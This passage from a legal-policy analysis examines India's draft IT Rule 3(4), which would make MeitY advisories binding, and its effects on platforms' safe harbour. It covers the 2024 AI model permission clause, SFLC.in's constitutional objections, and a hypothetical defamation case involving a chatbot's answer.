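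Tripathy, a technology lawyer, largely accepted that description of the revised advisory. She read much of the advisory as an explanation of Rule 3, so a company that ignored it might also break the Rule. She thought the permission clause was arguably an overreach, because the Act gives the ministry no power to license AI models. She also found that MeitY had cited no specific provision as the basis for either advisory.

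It was also unclear whether the Act covered chatbot makers. Chandrasekhar assumed that it did when he accused Gemini of violating the IT Rules. The Internet Governance Project, an academic research group, pointed out in 2024 that the Rules do not explicitly count AI models as intermediaries or publishers, and thought a court challenge was possible. MeitY withdrew the permission clause before any court ruled on it.

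The government still hasn't said whether chatbots in general are intermediaries. According to *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI, a member of Parliament asked about this in July 2026. The member also asked whether the government would issue guidelines separating AI systems that give access to other people's content from those that generate their own. Jitin Prasada, the minister of state for electronics and IT, replied that a system's status depends on "the nature of the service provided" and its functions. He announced no guidelines, so chatbot companies must still work out their own status.

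### Draft Rule 3(4)

On 30 March 2026, MeitY proposed to give its advisories legal force in *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders on the Draft amendments* (2026). Under draft Rule 3(4), an intermediary would have to follow any advisory, direction, guideline or similar document that the ministry issues by written order, if it concerns the "implementation, interpretation or operationalisation" of Part II of the IT Rules, which contains the due-diligence duties.

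The draft requires MeitY to issue an advisory in writing, state its legal basis, specify whom it covers and what they must do, and keep it consistent with the Act and the Rules. Complying with such an advisory then becomes part of due diligence under section 79, so a company that ignores it risks losing its safe harbour. ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) explains that platforms could previously contest an advisory or delay acting on it without a clearly defined statutory consequence.

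Readers of the draft disagree about how much protection a company would lose. ThePrint says it would become liable for all the content on its systems. *CCG NLUD's Written Submission* (Sarkar, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), from a research centre at National Law University Delhi, says it would lose immunity for the particular content involved. Suppose a site with 10 million videos ignores an advisory on labelling deepfakes. It would lose protection only for the unlabelled deepfakes on the narrower reading, while on ThePrint's reading anyone harmed by any of its videos could sue it.

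MeitY's description of the amendments as "clarificatory and procedural in nature" is hard to accept for Rule 3(4). The rule adds little when an advisory only repeats an existing duty, because a company that breaches that duty already risks its safe harbour. It matters when MeitY and a company disagree about what a duty requires. At present a court would decide between them, but under the draft the company would have to follow MeitY's interpretation until a court rejected it. Access Now's *Submission on the proposed amendments* (2026) calls the changes substantive and argues that they belong in primary legislation. It cites the withdrawn AI permission requirement as a warning about how quickly advisories can change.

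MeitY asked for comments by 14 April, then extended the deadline. In August an official said the ministry might notify Rule 3(4) separately from the other amendments, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). By early December MeitY appeared to have neither notified the rule nor withdrawn it.

Meanwhile, the government has begun to discuss changing the law itself. The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) quotes Krishnan, still MeitY's top civil servant, as saying in July that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation" on AI. Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026) describes early discussions about withdrawing safe harbour from platforms whose algorithms rank or promote posts. Its sources acknowledged that this would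 require an amendment to the IT Act. A November statement by SFLC.in (2026), citing the Indian Express, adds that the discussions also cover advance notice to the government about products. Advance notice is a milder demand than the permission MeitY sought in 2024, but would still involve the ministry before a launch.

### Whether an advisory can be law

SFLC.in first responded to the draft in its *Initial Statement on the Draft Information Technology* (2026). It followed with a call for public comments and a formal submission, both urging MeitY to withdraw all the amendments.

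Article 19(1)(a) of India's Constitution protects freedom of speech, and Article 19(2) allows the state to restrict it only by a "law" serving one of several listed purposes, such as public order. SFLC.in argues that advisories are not law in this sense because they lack statutory force. It relies on *Bijoe Emmanuel v. State of Kerala* (1986), a Supreme Court case about three Jehovah's Witness children whose school expelled them for standing silently during the national anthem instead of singing it. The state defended the expulsion with two education-department circulars. The Court ruled for the children, partly because the circulars had no statutory basis and so could not restrict a constitutional freedom.

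*Bijoe Emmanuel* fits the 2024 advisories well, since they too were departmental letters, but it fits draft Rule 3(4) less well. Kerala had no statutory rule requiring schools to obey its circulars, whereas MeitY proposes to make such a rule for its advisories. The judgment therefore helps SFLC.in only if the new rule is invalid.

SFLC.in cites section 87(3) of the IT Act, which requires the government to lay every rule before both Houses of Parliament for thirty days. Advisories do not go through this step, so SFLC.in concludes that the draft exceeds the Act by letting MeitY create the equivalent of rules without parliamentary oversight.

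SFLC.in's objection that an advisory "did not receive assent from Parliament" overstates Parliament's check on rules, which do not receive assent either. Rules can take effect before Parliament has looked at them, and they stand unless both Houses agree to change or annul them. Parliament would still lose some oversight if advisories became binding. It could annul Rule 3(4), but it would have to judge the rule without knowing what future advisories would demand, and it would have no similar power over each advisory.

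Sarkar and colleagues make a stronger case that the draft exceeds the Act. They argue that section 87 allows rules about the steps that make up due diligence, but draft Rule 3(4) binds companies in advance to whatever MeitY writes later, without describing any step. The Act's wording supports them. Section 79 requires intermediaries to follow guidelines that the government may "prescribe", and the Act defines "prescribed" as prescribed by rules. A guideline that MeitY sends by letter has not been prescribed in this way.

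Both submissions also cite the Bombay High Court's 2024 decision to strike down the 2023 rules on the government's fact-check unit. Under those rules, the unit would have identified false news about the government, and platforms that left it up would have risked losing their safe harbour. In its call for comments, SFLC.in (2026) points out that the 2023 rules covered only one type of content, while draft Rule 3(4) has no such limit. The comparison is a good one, but the government has appealed to the Supreme Court, which could reverse the decision.

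MeitY's best defence is that somebody has to explain how a rule works in practice. For example, the IT Rules require a "prominent" label on synthetic video, and an advisory could tell platforms what size counts as prominent. Few people would call that legislation. SFLC.in also asked for detailed technical standards on labels, although it wanted them in the rules. A court could therefore uphold draft Rule 3(4) for technical details and strike down an advisory that created a new duty.

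SFLC.in was thinking of the second kind when it warned in its formal submission that an advisory like "the one on AI Models, LLMs, and Gen AI" could bind companies "if issued after the Rules come into force". Its initial statement had said that such an advisory *would* be binding. The submission's wording is more accurate, because the advisory would first have to meet the draft's four conditions.

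### The permission clause and the four conditions

The permission clause of 1 March 2024 would have done badly under those conditions.

| Condition | Result for the permission clause | Could MeitY fix it by redrafting? |
|---|---|---|
| In writing | Passes, because MeitY issued a signed letter | No need |
| Legal basis stated | Fails, because MeitY cited no provision allowing it to require permission | Only by naming a provision, such as Rule 3, that does not mention permission |
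| Scope and requirements stated | Probably fails, because MeitY did not define "under-testing" or explain how to apply | Yes |
| Consistent with the Act and Rules | Fails if MeitY needs a power to license AI models | No |

The first three conditions mainly concern drafting, and a careful official could satisfy them, at least on paper. Consistency is the main obstacle, and how serious it is depends on what "consistent" means. MeitY could argue that the Act does not forbid a permission requirement, so the clause does not contradict it and merely helps platforms keep unlawful content off their systems. A company would reply that an advisory must rest on a power Parliament gave. The company has the better argument, because MeitY's reading would let the ministry demand almost anything the Act does not mention.

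The written-order requirement would probably also have undone Chandrasekhar's exemption for startups, which existed only in posts on X. A startup that relied on it could have lost its safe harbour.

The draft doesn't name anyone to check the conditions in advance, and ThePrint notes that it requires no judicial oversight before a direction takes effect. A company that thinks an advisory is invalid can ask a High Court to strike it down, or ignore it and argue that it is invalid if somebody sues. Ignoring it is risky because the company won't learn whether it had safe harbour until after it has been sued.

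### Over-removal and secret directions

SFLC.in expects platforms that fear losing safe harbour to remove lawful posts, particularly those critical of the government, and calls the result "censorship by proxy". Suppose a post earns a platform one rupee in advertising, and leaving it up carries a one-in-10,000 chance of a lawsuit costing 1 million rupees. The expected cost is 100 rupees, which safe harbour exists largely to remove. Without that protection, a platform that cares only about money takes the post down, even though it is almost certainly lawful.

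The Internet Freedom Foundation separately made a similar prediction. ThePrint's *Meity moots IT rules tweaks to mandate platforms’ compliance with advisories, SOPs* (2026) quotes its warning that a company might lose its protection for any failure to follow a MeitY instrument, "however vague, however rapidly issued".

The evidence for over-removal is suggestive. Access Now points to Germany, where a law gave platforms 24 hours to remove manifestly unlawful posts and courts had to order platforms to restore some lawful ones. In India, Human Rights Watch (2026) found that X had told scores of users since February that their posts were blocked there, many of them satire or posts by opposition politicians. These blocks support SFLC.in's fear that officials would use new powers against critics. They are weaker evidence of over-removal because the government had ordered platforms to block posts,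 so the companies did not have to guess what it wanted.

A pending case may provide better evidence. LiveLaw (2026), a legal news service, has asked the Delhi High Court to restore two Instagram videos reporting on Supreme Court proceedings, which were restricted in India. It also objects to mandatory automated blocking under the IT Rules. The court called for responses on 19 November. If an automated system misclassified accurate court reporting as unlawful, the case would be a good example of SFLC.in's concern, though under existing rules.

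Recent advisories show what draft Rule 3(4) might make compulsory. In October, MeitY urged platforms to act quickly on misleading content during protests, as Hindustan Times' *MeitY urges platforms to act quickly on misleading content amid protests* (2026) reports. It asked for labels, added context and awareness campaigns, and told platforms to stay within the Act and the Rules. A platform can now weigh that request against its own judgment of a disputed post. If the advisory were binding, a platform that waited for better information might fail to meet its due diligence obligations.

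SFLC.in also objects that such directions could remain secret. The draft requires MeitY to write them down but not to publish them or consult anyone first. SFLC.in's examples are an order to pre-install a government app, Sanchar Saathi, on phones and a directive tying messaging accounts to SIM cards. It says the public learned of their effects only through reporters and online creators. Both directions came from the Department of Telecommunications, so they are evidence of how the government acts more broadly, not of MeitY's own practice. But the objection holds without them, because users cannot challenge an advisory they have never heard of. A duty to publish every binding advisory would largely fix this with little extra work.

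MeitY has since moved towards openness about takedowns. In October a High Court held that telling affected users about takedown orders is essential to natural justice, according to Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) describes a December advisory asking platforms to show users the government notices against their posts. The advisory excludes blocking orders under section 69A, a separate power in the IT Act, and does not require MeitY to publish its own advisories. It also complicates SFLC.in's objection to binding advisories, because users would benefit if this one were binding.

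### Actual knowledge

SFLC.in's remaining objection rests on *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, a 2015 Supreme Court judgment. Under section 79, an intermediary loses protection if it has "actual knowledge" of unlawful content and fails to remove it. The Court read "actual knowledge" narrowly, to mean knowledge of a court order or a government notification, because it feared that companies would otherwise have to judge millions of complaints themselves. SFLC.in argues that draft Rule 3(4) lowers this standard by making companies obey advisories, guidelines and other documents that are neither court orders nor government notifications.

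It also cites the judgment to argue that safe harbour is "not a conditional privilege that can be withdrawn by executive discretion". The point about discretion is fair, since the Court restricted how the government could trigger a removal duty. But safe harbour is conditional, and Nishith Desai Associates' *Revised framework for takedown notices to online intermediaries* describes it as protection for companies that comply with the Act and the Rules.

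The draft does not change the definition of actual knowledge in Rule 3(1)(d) either, which MeitY amended in October 2025. Lexplosion's *MeitY revises intermediary obligations under IT Rules 2021* (2025) explains that actual knowledge now requires a court order or a reasoned written notice from an authorised officer. Press Information Bureau's *Government notifies amendments to Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, 2021* (2025) adds that a senior official must authorise the notice and that the government must review notices periodically. An advisory telling platforms to delete a particular post without these steps would conflict with the Rules and fail the consistency condition.

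An advisory aimed at a whole category of posts is harder to stop. MeitY could tell platforms to prevent "misleading content about protests" without identifying a single post, and could call this due diligence without invoking actual knowledge. The platform would then have to search for such posts and decide which were misleading, a kind of judgment the Court had tried to spare companies. Sarkar and colleagues come closer to addressing this problem than SFLC.in does when they argue that section 79 calls for the government to identify specific content to a specific company.

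### A chatbot's answer under a binding advisory

Suppose MeitY reissued the first advisory word for word after Rule 3(4) took effect. A company that runs both a chatbot and a video site launches a new model without permission. A user asks the chatbot whether a minister is a fascist, and it replies that some scholars have described his policies that way. The user reads the answer aloud in a video and posts it on the company's site, and the minister sues the company for defamation.

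The company claims safe harbour because the user made the video. Under the current Rules, the minister would have to show that the company had breached an existing duty, for instance by ignoring a court order to remove the video. Under the binding advisory, he could also argue that the company had launched an "unreliable" model without permission and had permitted "bias". The court would then have to decide whether the advisory met the four conditions.

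The company would have a good chance of winning, since the permission clause probably fails. But its lawyers could not promise that before the launch, and they could offer even less guidance on how to avoid "any bias". The simplest precaution would be to make the chatbot refuse all questions about politicians, including a voter's question about how a candidate had voted on a farm bill. SFLC.in wrote about the removal of users' posts, not about chatbots, but the incentive is the same.

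The result changes if the company runs only the chatbot and a court decides that the company is not an intermediary. Draft Rule 3(4) would not apply, although the minister could sue the company directly over the chatbot's output. The draft would therefore give MeitY the most influence over companies such as Google, which run a chatbot and host millions of users' posts. The draft does not settle whether such a company could lose its protection for the videos because of a failure involving the chatbot.
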